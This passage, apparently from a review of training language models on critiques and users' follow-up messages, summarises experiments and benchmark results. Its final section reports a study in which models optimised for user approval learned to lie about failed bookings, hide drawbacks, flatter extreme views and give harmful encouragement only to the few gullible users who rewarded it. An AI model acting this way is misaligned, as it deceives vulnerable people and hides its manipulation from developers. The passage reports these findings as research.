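For each prompt, the model writes several drafts. A judge, which is another language model, scores each draft and writes a critique. The model reads the critique and writes a refinement, which also receives a score. Drafts and refinements then compete in one group, and training adjusts the probability of each according to

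advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose two drafts score 0.2 and 0.4, and their refinements score 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the model more likely to produce the refinements and less likely to produce the drafts when given the original prompt without a critique. A further update trains the model to make better use of critiques.

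A bad critique does less harm here than in ILF, as long as the score is right. If following the critique leads to a worse reply, the refinement should score below the average and become less likely.

On ten tests of simulated human behavior, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.533 before training, 0.678 after ordinary GRPO and 0.726 after DITTO, which used written critiques. DITTO scored higher than GRPO on eight of the ten tests. In role plays where a character had to keep a secret, GRPO made the model worse during training, while DITTO preserved the ability better. The critiques came from a language model, so these results don't show how well the method would work with human comments, which would also be much slower to collect.

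### When a comment spreads to other requests

If a parent tells a chatbot "no nuts at school," it should leave nuts out of recipes for the class, but it might stop suggesting them to everyone. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) call this overgeneralization in *RLVF*. They measured it with 100 comments that were each meant for only some requests, such as a comment asking the model not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss. The researchers wrote half of the comments and GPT-4 wrote the rest.

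The researchers tested several ways of applying each comment to a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 usually scored whether a new reply followed the comment better or worse than the original model's reply, on a scale from −1 to 1, though a simple rule was enough for some comments, such as those about length. The researchers averaged these scores on requests where the comment applied. On other requests, where the replies should have stayed the same, they averaged the size of the change in either direction.

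| Method | Improvement where the comment applied | Change where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Put the comment in every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitate revised replies | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Same, but also imitate original replies to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Prefer revised replies to original ones | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO, the proposed remedy | 0.56 | 0.15 |

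When every prompt included the comment, the model changed its replies considerably even where the comment was irrelevant, despite instructions to use it only when it applied. Training the model to imitate revised replies, which is close to what ILF does, also changed its replies to requests the comment didn't apply to. The exact size of the problem is uncertain because the average counts changes in both directions, so it includes random variation in GPT-4's judgments as well as real changes in the model.

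C3PO creates examples of where a comment should and shouldn't apply. For the comment that Python coding questions should be answered only with code, GPT-4 writes requests where it applies, such as one for a simple queue in Python, and similar requests where it doesn't, such as a question about good C++ libraries. A third set of requests, about subjects like the Haitian revolution, comes from an existing dataset.

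The model answers all of these as usual, then revises its answers to the Python questions to follow the comment. The training loss is

preference loss on relevant requests + λ₁ × imitation loss on unrelated requests + λ₂ × imitation loss on similar-looking requests.

The preference loss comes from direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Here it trains the model to favor the revised answers over the originals. The imitation losses, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train the model to keep its original answers elsewhere.

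C3PO caused less unwanted change than putting the comment in every prompt (0.15 versus 0.50), but also less improvement on relevant requests (0.56 versus 0.68). The researchers also trained a separate set of weight changes for each of two comments and added the sets together. In ten such pairs, the combined model followed both comments about as well as the separate models had, with no extra change elsewhere. A popular chatbot would receive far more than two comments, and many would conflict.

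GPT-4 determined where each comment applied and then graded most of the results. If it misinterpreted a comment's scope the same way in both steps, the evaluation would not reveal the mistake. For example, only the parent who wrote "No nuts at school" knows whether it applies to this class, every child's party or anything the family bakes.

ILF could have a similar problem even though each comment concerns a single output. In the summary study, 77% of comments were about how well the summary covered the post. A policy trained on the refinements might learn to add detail to every summary, including those that were already complete. The researchers did not test for this.

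### Following the words of a critique

Suppose someone comments that a recipe should mention the oven temperature, and the refining model adds "bake at the correct oven temperature" without giving a number. A selector that picks the refinement most similar to the comment would probably choose this one, and the policy would learn to write it.

Choosing the refinement most similar to the comment is unreliable in practice. Scheurer and colleagues had some success with this method in 2022, when their comments described what a good summary should contain. In the 2023 study, which had more varied comments, people preferred the most similar refinement over a random one only 48.3% of the time. A comment like "this misses the point" has little in common with any good summary.

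Asking a model whether the refinement incorporated the comment raised this figure to 56.0%. Even so, about 43% of the refinements it selected failed to address the comment's main point, and the policy was trained on them. The researchers did not count how many of these failed refinements repeated the comment's words without acting on them, so echoing is only one possible cause. The same model wrote and selected the refinements, which may have made some failures harder to catch. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model it criticizes.

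Choosing the longest refinement did better than either selector, at 65.0%. This makes sense when most comments ask for missing information and no summary can exceed 48 tokens. Without that limit, a policy could learn to add text whether or not it answered the comment.

Luo and colleagues observed the opposite problem. When the praise in their prompts mentioned conciseness, the model's answers kept getting shorter during the second stage of training, and the training became unstable. They think short answers received praise for being concise, which taught the model to write even shorter ones. After they removed comments about length, answers grew steadily longer.

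In DITTO's training, the same judge writes the critiques and gives the scores. The critiques therefore also contain information about what this judge scores highly, and the policy could plausibly learn to raise its scores without behaving more like a person. However, the improvement in secret-keeping suggests that critiques can also prevent some of the damage caused by training on scores alone.

A critique can also be wrong. If an annotator mistakenly comments that the woman in the Reddit post is married, a refinement that calls her boyfriend her husband follows the comment perfectly but is false. The selector in the 2023 study chose refinements mostly by whether they followed the comment, so it could favor one that repeated an annotator's mistake. Someone could exploit this to poison the data, but the study did not test false comments. The code experiment was better protected because the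 researchers checked the comments by hand and automatic tests rejected any refinement that didn't work.

Chen and colleagues tested irrelevant comments. Before any training, the code model repaired 13.8% of the failed programs within ten attempts when given the right comment, and 4.0% when given a comment about a different program. The model was clearly using the comments, but the researchers didn't test it on the same repairs without a comment, so the result doesn't show whether an irrelevant comment is worse than none.

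Luo and colleagues measured 17.1% accuracy under harsh criticism, the clearest evidence that following comments can make a model less accurate. Their model had learned to produce the kind of answer each comment described, so it gave poor answers when the comment was harsh, as it was trained to do. This differs from accepting a false correction, such as when a user insists that a right answer is wrong. Training a model to accept comments might well make it more likely to do that too, but none of these experiments measured it.

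## Learning from the user's next message in ordinary chats

The critiques in the previous section came from people or models asked to write them. In ordinary chats, users often correct the reply, repeat the request or ask for a different tone in their next message. The self-feeding chatbot and BlenderBot 2 used these messages mainly to estimate whether the user was satisfied. In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the University of Zurich and MIT trained language models on the full text of the messages, without asking users for anything extra.

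### Scoring the old reply again

The method is self-distillation, as described in the first section. The model scores each token of its earlier reply with and without the user's follow-up in the prompt, and the change in log probability is the training signal. The prompt presents the follow-up as a future message that should guide the answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user writes, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.20 before the complaint was added to the prompt and 0.05 after. The signal is log(0.05 / 0.20) = −1.39, so training makes the comma less likely. The signal covers only tokens in the old reply, so it can't directly reward stopping after "YES". But making the comma less likely makes the alternatives, including stopping, more likely.

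The method needs no reward model, because the model being trained supplies both probabilities. It also doesn't need a new reply, whereas imitation learning from language feedback has a model write several. The model just processes the old reply a second time, which takes much less compute than writing a new one. Once the follow-up no longer changes the model's predictions, the signal is zero, so training doesn't change the model.

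A follow-up on an unrelated topic should also have little effect. In another example, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then writes, "What is 27*4?" The signal stayed close to zero throughout the email. When the follow-up instead asked for a formal rewrite, the signal was strongly negative on words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". Kleine Buening and colleagues show 24 such cases, chosen as illustrations. They occasionally saw weakly positive signals after a change of subject, so training can slightly reinforce a reply when the user moves on, even if the user has given up.

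### What the link to a hidden reward assumes

RLHF estimates people's reward from their choices. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that their method implicitly maximizes the user's own hidden reward, provided that two assumptions hold. The first is that users are more likely to send follow-ups that bring them more reward, with each message's usual probability multiplied by exp(reward). A reply's reward is then the average over the follow-ups that users would send after it. The second assumption is that the model reacts to a follow-up according to Bayes' rule, raising the probability of replies that would make this follow-up more likely. Averaged over follow-ups, the signal for a whole reply is then

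reward − log Z,

where Z is the factor that makes the probabilities of all possible follow-ups add up to 1.

Because Z differs from reply to reply, maximizing the signal is not quite the same as maximizing the reward. If every possible follow-up to a reply is equally rewarding, log Z equals the reward and the signal is zero, however good the reply is.

The second assumption is also hard to reconcile with the "YES or NO" example. Suppose the model gives a long answer half the time, and users send this complaint after 60% of long answers and 1% of one-word answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer was long, given only the complaint, is 98%. The signal for the long answer would then be log(0.98 / 0.50), or about +0.68, so training would reinforce the mistake. The method avoids this because its prompt presents the complaint as guidance, and a model that follows instructions well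 will act on it. Luo and colleagues trained their model to make the literal inference, which is why it answered so badly after harsh criticism.

The researchers describe their assumptions as idealized and offer the result as an interpretation. The case for the method rests on the experiments.

### Fourteen thousand conversations

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) took its training data from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. WildChat's creators gave people free access in exchange for permission to share the logs. *WildFeedback* used GPT-4 to search the 148,715 conversations with more than one turn for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanking the model or asking for a revision. GPT-4 then summarized what each user seemed to want and wrote a reply to match, which the researchers paired with the reply that had disappointed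 the user. This produced 20,281 examples for preference training.

Kleine Buening and colleagues needed only the logged conversations. About 6,000 had no follow-up from the user, and the other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of the conversation so far, a reply and the user's next message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the models being trained rescored text that other models had generated. Correcting for this properly would require the probabilities that the GPT models gave each token, which the logs don't contain, so the researchers accepted the resulting bias.

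They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge replies, IFEval uses a program to check whether replies follow precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
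| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most of the gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's improvement means it answered about six more correctly. Qwen3-8B's improvement on all five tests is encouraging, since training on messy chats could easily have damaged its other abilities.

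Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, had by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval but got worse at maths and coding. The researchers suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably, which might explain the losses but not the large AlpacaEval gain. The model may have learned a style from the follow-ups that the judge rated highly, without getting better at hard problems.

The last row of the table comes from 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but by about half as much, and its maths and coding score fell slightly. The method can therefore work on unfiltered conversations, although filtering helps.

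Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged replies lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2, so the gains did not come from copying the GPT models. The paper has no comparable test with follow-ups taken from unrelated conversations. Such a test would separate the effect of what users wrote from the effect of prompting the model to expect guidance.

### Simulated users with fixed tastes

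A model could also learn from follow-up messages as they arrive and adapt to one person. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on real conversations and users' longer histories. It predicts major gains from continuous updating, but its experiments use only a fixed dataset. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested continuous updating with simulated users.

In the first test, Qwen3-4B summarized Reddit posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Qwen3-8B played the user and judged the summaries. It preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. These results matched or exceeded those of the original model with a description of the user's tastes in its prompt. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model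 soon changed its style to match.

In a second test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. The preferences included avoiding emojis and leaving out filler praise such as "Good question." Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as judge and also played the users, because smaller models had proved too unreliable in the user role.

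Real users would be harder to learn from than the simulator, which was told to react briefly and comment only on the given preferences. The judge scored only style and was told to ignore factual errors, so a model could have scored 95% while its summaries became less accurate. These tests show that the method can quickly pick up a consistent preference, but not how well it would infer one that a person mentions once in ten messages.

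### How common feedback is

The method would provide little training data if only a few users reacted to replies, and published estimates of how often they do vary widely. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection in which people tried out many models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, including 34 chosen at random from WildChat.

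| Who counted | Data | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | WildChat | GPT-4, with 18 signs | 12.8% of conversations |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | WildChat | Language model, with 5 categories | 48.5% of conversations |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M | By hand, with 5 categories | 77 of 223 conversations |
| Liu and colleagues | WildChat | By hand, with the same 5 categories | 30 of 34 second messages |

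All these counts exclude conversations with only one user message. The three WildChat counts still range from about an eighth to nearly nine-tenths. The sample of 34 is small, but chance alone can't explain a gap this large.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as feedback. The five categories are praise, repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, and asking for something the reply should have included. The last category is hard to distinguish from an ordinary next question. In one conversation, a user asked how the model worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The language model that searched for feedback labeled this as a sign that the first answer was incomplete, while the human annotator labeled it a new request.

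The automatic search was also inaccurate. In the hand-labeled conversations, it flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Applied to all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, it produced 173,859 examples, of which only about 75,000 would be real if the same error rate held. Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt for a different model, GPT-4o-mini. In their fully labeled conversations, 61% of the passages it flagged were correct, but it found only 36% of the feedback.

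Most feedback is negative. Only 9 of the 101 hand-labeled cases were praise, which makes sense because users may get a better answer by correcting the chatbot but not by thanking it. Users also seem to complain more readily to better chatbots. In a sample of 100 conversations with the self-feeding chatbot, annotators found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. That is less than half the rate in the LMSYS conversations, even with praise excluded from both.

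Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the detection problem by training on every follow-up and relying on irrelevant ones to produce little signal. Their method still works better on conversations selected beforehand, so detection errors affect it indirectly.

### Whether the words add anything

Even where feedback is common, something else could explain the gain from training on it. In 2024 Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about 8,400 replies that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 78% of the time. When they trained on the same number of random replies instead, the figure was 75%. Mistral-7B had no earlier chat training, so it mostly learned how a chatbot answers, and choosing praised replies added a few points at most. Further training that also used complaints brought the figure to 79%.

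Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps. They took requests whose replies had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer them in two ways, either from scratch or after reading the old reply and the complaint. They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters to give these answers to the original requests. MT-Bench consists of 80 short, hand-written conversations, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users. These are the results for training on WildChat:

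| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench. On LMSYS data, it again lowered both WildBench scores. The researchers suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. The training examples may encourage such guessing because they omit the complaint that explains the change.

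Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had two models revise replies with and without the user's feedback, and used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge whether each revision had fixed the problem. They used 1,000 real cases and another 2,000 that they made by planting errors, such as reversed cause and effect, in answers to difficult questions.

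| Reviser | Replies | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real | 26% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |

They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better of the two revisions without showing it the feedback. On the real cases, it preferred the revisions made without feedback. Even when only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, it chose that version 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B, counting ties as failures. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that judges struggle to recognize fixes that a model of similar ability could not have found alone, and that they reward changes of style instead. In 2024, Shi and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 often failed to favor the replies that matched a user's wishes until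 it received a summary of those wishes.

The evidence is stronger for the planted errors, where the researchers knew what was wrong. For these errors, the judge chose the only corrected version 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9% for Qwen3-8B. On real chats, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided whether a problem was fixed by checking the revision against the user's feedback, which favors a reviser that had read that feedback. Its decisions also agreed poorly with a human annotator's, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

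Biased judging could explain part of what Liu and colleagues found. On LMSYS data, their reward model scored answers that used the complaint above those written from scratch only 19% of the time. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. That is still no better than a tie, so hiding the complaint from the judge doesn't explain the whole result. The 2026 study also trained no models, and a complaint that helps a model repair one reply can still be a poor guide to how it should answer the next user.

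### Sorting feedback before training

Before testing real feedback in their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove any that shouldn't apply to everyone who asks the same question, such as a follow-up request to make a pasta recipe vegan. This left only 47.9% of the feedback.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, build such sorting into training. The model first splits a follow-up message into single points and compares each with the original request. It then gives each point one of three labels:

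- Fix: every fully correct reply to the request would have to satisfy the point, as with a factual correction.
- Spec: a correct reply could satisfy the point but doesn't have to, as with a request for an analogy about kitchens.
- Null: the point gives no reliable guidance for this request, as when the user asks for an unrelated poem.

For Qwen3-8B, 19.4% of the points in real conversations were Fix, 42.9% were Spec and 37.7% were Null. Under this scheme, only the Fix points should change how the model answers by default.

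Li and colleagues train two small sets of additional weights, called the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist learns from Fix points by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. The Specialist learns from Spec points. It takes the request and the Generalist's reply as input, and either leaves the reply unchanged or suggests an optional improvement, which the Generalist carries out. The Specialist doesn't receive the user's feedback when it is in use, so it has to predict from the request whether an improvement fits. Null points are not used to train the Generalist and provide no improvements for the Specialist to learn.

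They compared this approach with the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, using 15,000 examples from WildFB, another dataset drawn from WildChat.

| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.55 | 44.51 | 62.32 |
| Self-distillation from whole follow-ups | 79.82 | 41.76 | 60.47 |
| Generalist only | 84.40 | 47.02 | 62.15 |
| Generalist and Specialist | 86.44 | 47.68 | 62.15 |

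In the second row, training on whole follow-ups lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on all three tests, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues reported that it raised them. Scores also fell for a second model, Ministral3-14B. The drop on IFEval is about three times the standard deviation across five runs, so it is unlikely to be chance. The original gain of 1.1 points is only slightly larger than that standard deviation.

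Several differences between the experiments could matter. WildFB selects conversations differently from WildFeedback, and Li and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and scored IFEval more strictly. They also kept the original learning rate, batch size and number of passes, which may not suit the new setup. Each team obtained the result that favored its own method. An independent comparison on the same conversations would help settle whether learning from whole follow-ups improves a model or harms it.

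It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from sorting. When Li and colleagues trained the Generalist on Spec points as well as Fix points, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 47.02 to 44.63, close to its score before training. This supports keeping optional preferences out of the model's default behavior. However, the same change slightly raised Ministral3-14B's score, from 64.27 to 64.61. Training the Specialist on examples of replies to leave alone made a larger difference. Without them, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score dropped from 86.44 to 72.18, probably because unnecessary changes broke instructions that the first reply had followed.

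The same study suggests that tests with simulated users overstate how useful follow-up messages are. A language model judged that 50.4% of real follow-ups were relevant, identified a problem and were specific enough to act on, compared with 97.0% of simulated ones. The gap was almost as large when similar tasks were compared. The rapid personalization in the earlier tests relied on simulated feedback, so it would probably be slower with real people.

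Sorting feedback by its relation to the request doesn't reveal whether the user is honest. A false correction could pass as a Fix if the model doesn't know that it is false. Liu and colleagues found that some users also praise a model for complying with a harmful request. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding principles to the prompt that presents the follow-up to guide how the model interprets feedback. They warn that users could steer a continually updated model toward unsafe or manipulative behavior over time, and acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish benign follow-ups from adversarial ones.

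## When users thank, flatter or mislead the model

Training on follow-up messages depends on users' reactions reflecting the quality of the replies. But people also thank an assistant out of politeness, approve of work they can't check, and reward replies that flatter them. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tests what happens when a small model trains on such reactions every night. The study covers 127 simulated runs, most lasting between two weeks and a year.

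### Choosing each night's lessons

In most of the runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters worked as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day it received 30 requests, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and had up to 15 steps for each to search, browse and buy. A simulated customer then reacted. At night, a judge picked the attempts that seemed good enough to learn from, and the model trained to imitate them, along with lessons from recent nights. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on 50 other requests and scored it from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched them.

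The first experiment compared these judges:

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the customer gave, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own review of the attempt | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the customer's words | The same review, plus the reaction | 23.1 |
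| None | No training | 14.2 |

The true outcome is an upper bound, since an assistant in real use would rarely have it. When the model judged itself, it learned almost as fast at first, reaching 55 by day 7, but then lost about half of that in a week. Kongsilp did five year-long runs of the version that also used what the customer said. Their average final score was 5, and three of them scored 0. A single year-long run with the true outcome as judge finished at 61.

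The self-judged runs accepted many failures, which made up 17% to 47% of their lessons. This is probably part of the explanation, but among these runs alone, the share of failures only weakly predicted the final score. The training also differed in that the model got a second try at rejected requests under every judge except the true outcome, and successful retries became extra training data.

The model learned a fairly basic skill, which was to buy something before it ran out of steps. Before training, it bought something for only 19% of the test requests and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training with its attempts judged by the true outcome, it bought something for 99% of them, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. The runs that collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything. A subtler skill might take longer to learn, or be harder to destroy.

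### Polite customers who leave with nothing

Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge the assistant's attempts from the customer's reaction. This model received the request, what the customer did next and what the customer wrote, but not what the assistant had done. It scored the reaction 100, 80, 20 or 0, or abstained if the reaction was unclear. The assistant trained on attempts that scored 100 or 80. The judging model stayed frozen during each run, so the assistant's training could not change the scoring standard.

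The first version learned from satisfaction labels on real chats. With a simulated customer who reacted in plain, fixed sentences, four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14.

Kongsilp then made the customers more realistic. When the assistant bought nothing, they gave up politely about half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise said nothing. A second version of the reader had learned from a larger model's labels, which covered difficult reactions such as sarcasm. Two of its five runs reached 55 and 57, close to the upper bound of 62. The other three fell to 3 or below after the first night and never recovered.

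Each of those three had trained on one to three conversations in which the customer politely gave up. The customer who wanted loafers got nothing, but said that was perfectly fine, thanked the assistant for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score, with a confidence of 0.92, so the assistant learned to imitate an attempt in which it had bought nothing.

The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It excludes sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort, and the reader scores only what remains. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also rejected more real approval, recognizing 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

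A low error rate matters because failures are common at the start. If practice went like the tests, about 24 of the first day's 30 attempts ended without a purchase, and about 12 of those ended in a polite give-up. At an error rate of 15.8%, the model would learn from about two of the 12 as if they were successes on the first night. At 1.0%, it would learn from a false success about once in eight nights, but across five runs there would still be a 45% chance that at least one run did so on its first night.

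One of the five runs with the stricter reader learned from a single exchange in which the user politely gave up on the first night, and its score fell to 0. The other four scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the upper bound of 63. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, while the runs judged by the true outcome still averaged 62.

Failures made up at most 10% of those four runs' lessons, so they don't explain the fade. The strict reader accepted about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the true outcome, so the model may have had too little to learn from. But runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks. Limiting the true outcome to two lessons a day would help show whether too few lessons caused the fade, but Kongsilp did not run that test.

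The 1.0% error rate may also be too low. Kongsilp wrote the third version's labeling guide after seeing the second version fail, and the guide includes an example almost identical to the loafers customer's reply. Using a larger model to read the reactions wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. The larger model that supplied the labels mistook about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions it had written itself for approval.

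### Customers who cannot see the outcome

WebShop's simulated customers knew whether the assistant had bought the right thing. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. In τ²-bench, the assistant changes records in a database that the customer can't see. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters practiced on airline and retail requests for 30 days.

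Of the 444 conversations that the strict reader accepted, only 89 had actually succeeded. In the other 80%, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The assistant didn't complete the task, but the customer wrote that everything was perfect. The reader correctly identified the customer as satisfied. A better reader couldn't have prevented this mistake, because the customer didn't know about the failure.

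| 1.7-billion-parameter model | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practiced) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |
| Learning from true outcomes | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |

The airline results are the clearest evidence that the false thanks harmed the model. Much of the overall decline must have another cause, because the model also got worse when it trained only on real successes. About three-quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, so the model may have specialized in them and become worse at the others. The smaller model declined by similar amounts with either judge. Each condition had only three runs, and there was no untrained run for comparison.

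### A few bad lessons

Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The Spearman rank correlation, which is −1 when one ranking exactly reverses the other, was −0.81 across all runs and −0.61 without the runs judged by the true outcome. This relationship is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures, so any further lessons it accepts must be failures too.

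The first night gives better evidence, since every run started at about the same level. Of 20 WebShop runs with a reaction reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one accepted no lessons and scored 6, and the rest scored at least 28. Those first nights contained at most six lessons, so a single failure could make up most of the training. A company that pools feedback from millions of users would be much less vulnerable to one misread goodbye, but it would still be vulnerable if many users made the same mistake.

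Both models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may judge their own work better. All the customers were simulated, and Kongsilp chose how often they would be polite about a failure. Real customers could be more or less forgiving. But the problem with unseen outcomes applies to models of any size whenever users rate something they can't check.

### Targeting the users who reward bad advice

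In Kongsilp's experiments, customers' reactions misled the model. A model trained to increase users' approval can also learn to mislead users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. They had the model talk to simulated users and trained it over several rounds on the users' ratings of its replies.

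| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | A booking that seemed to work, although the booking tool had failed | To say it had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying it, which led to a good experience and higher ratings | To leave out the drawbacks |
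| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers also found them in Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style chat experiment with only some users rewarding harmful encouragement, since it is unrealistic to assume that everyone would. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It told them apart by their background descriptions, which contained hints that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model also learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions differed in other ways.

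Suppose 98 of 100 users reward sound advice and two reward encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs up, while one that correctly identifies the two and encourages them earns all 100. The developer would see a small rise in approval, and someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. Models trained on paid annotators' ratings usually can't tailor their replies this way, because they have no information about the individual annotator, but they can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

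The researchers tried two kinds of mitigation, the first of which was mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the behavior, often showing no change after training and none at all for the model that targeted 2% of users.

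The other mitigation used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from traveling. The filter was worse at catching this behavior. In the therapy-style chats and political questions, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

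When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. A developer could easily mistake this reasoning for concern. The researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning, so the bias must have carried over from training on its replies.

The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but it does not measure how many real users would do so. The researchers built the rewards into the simulation, and they describe the reward for risky actions as unrealistic.

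### What real users approve of

Later studies of real people partly fill this gap. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

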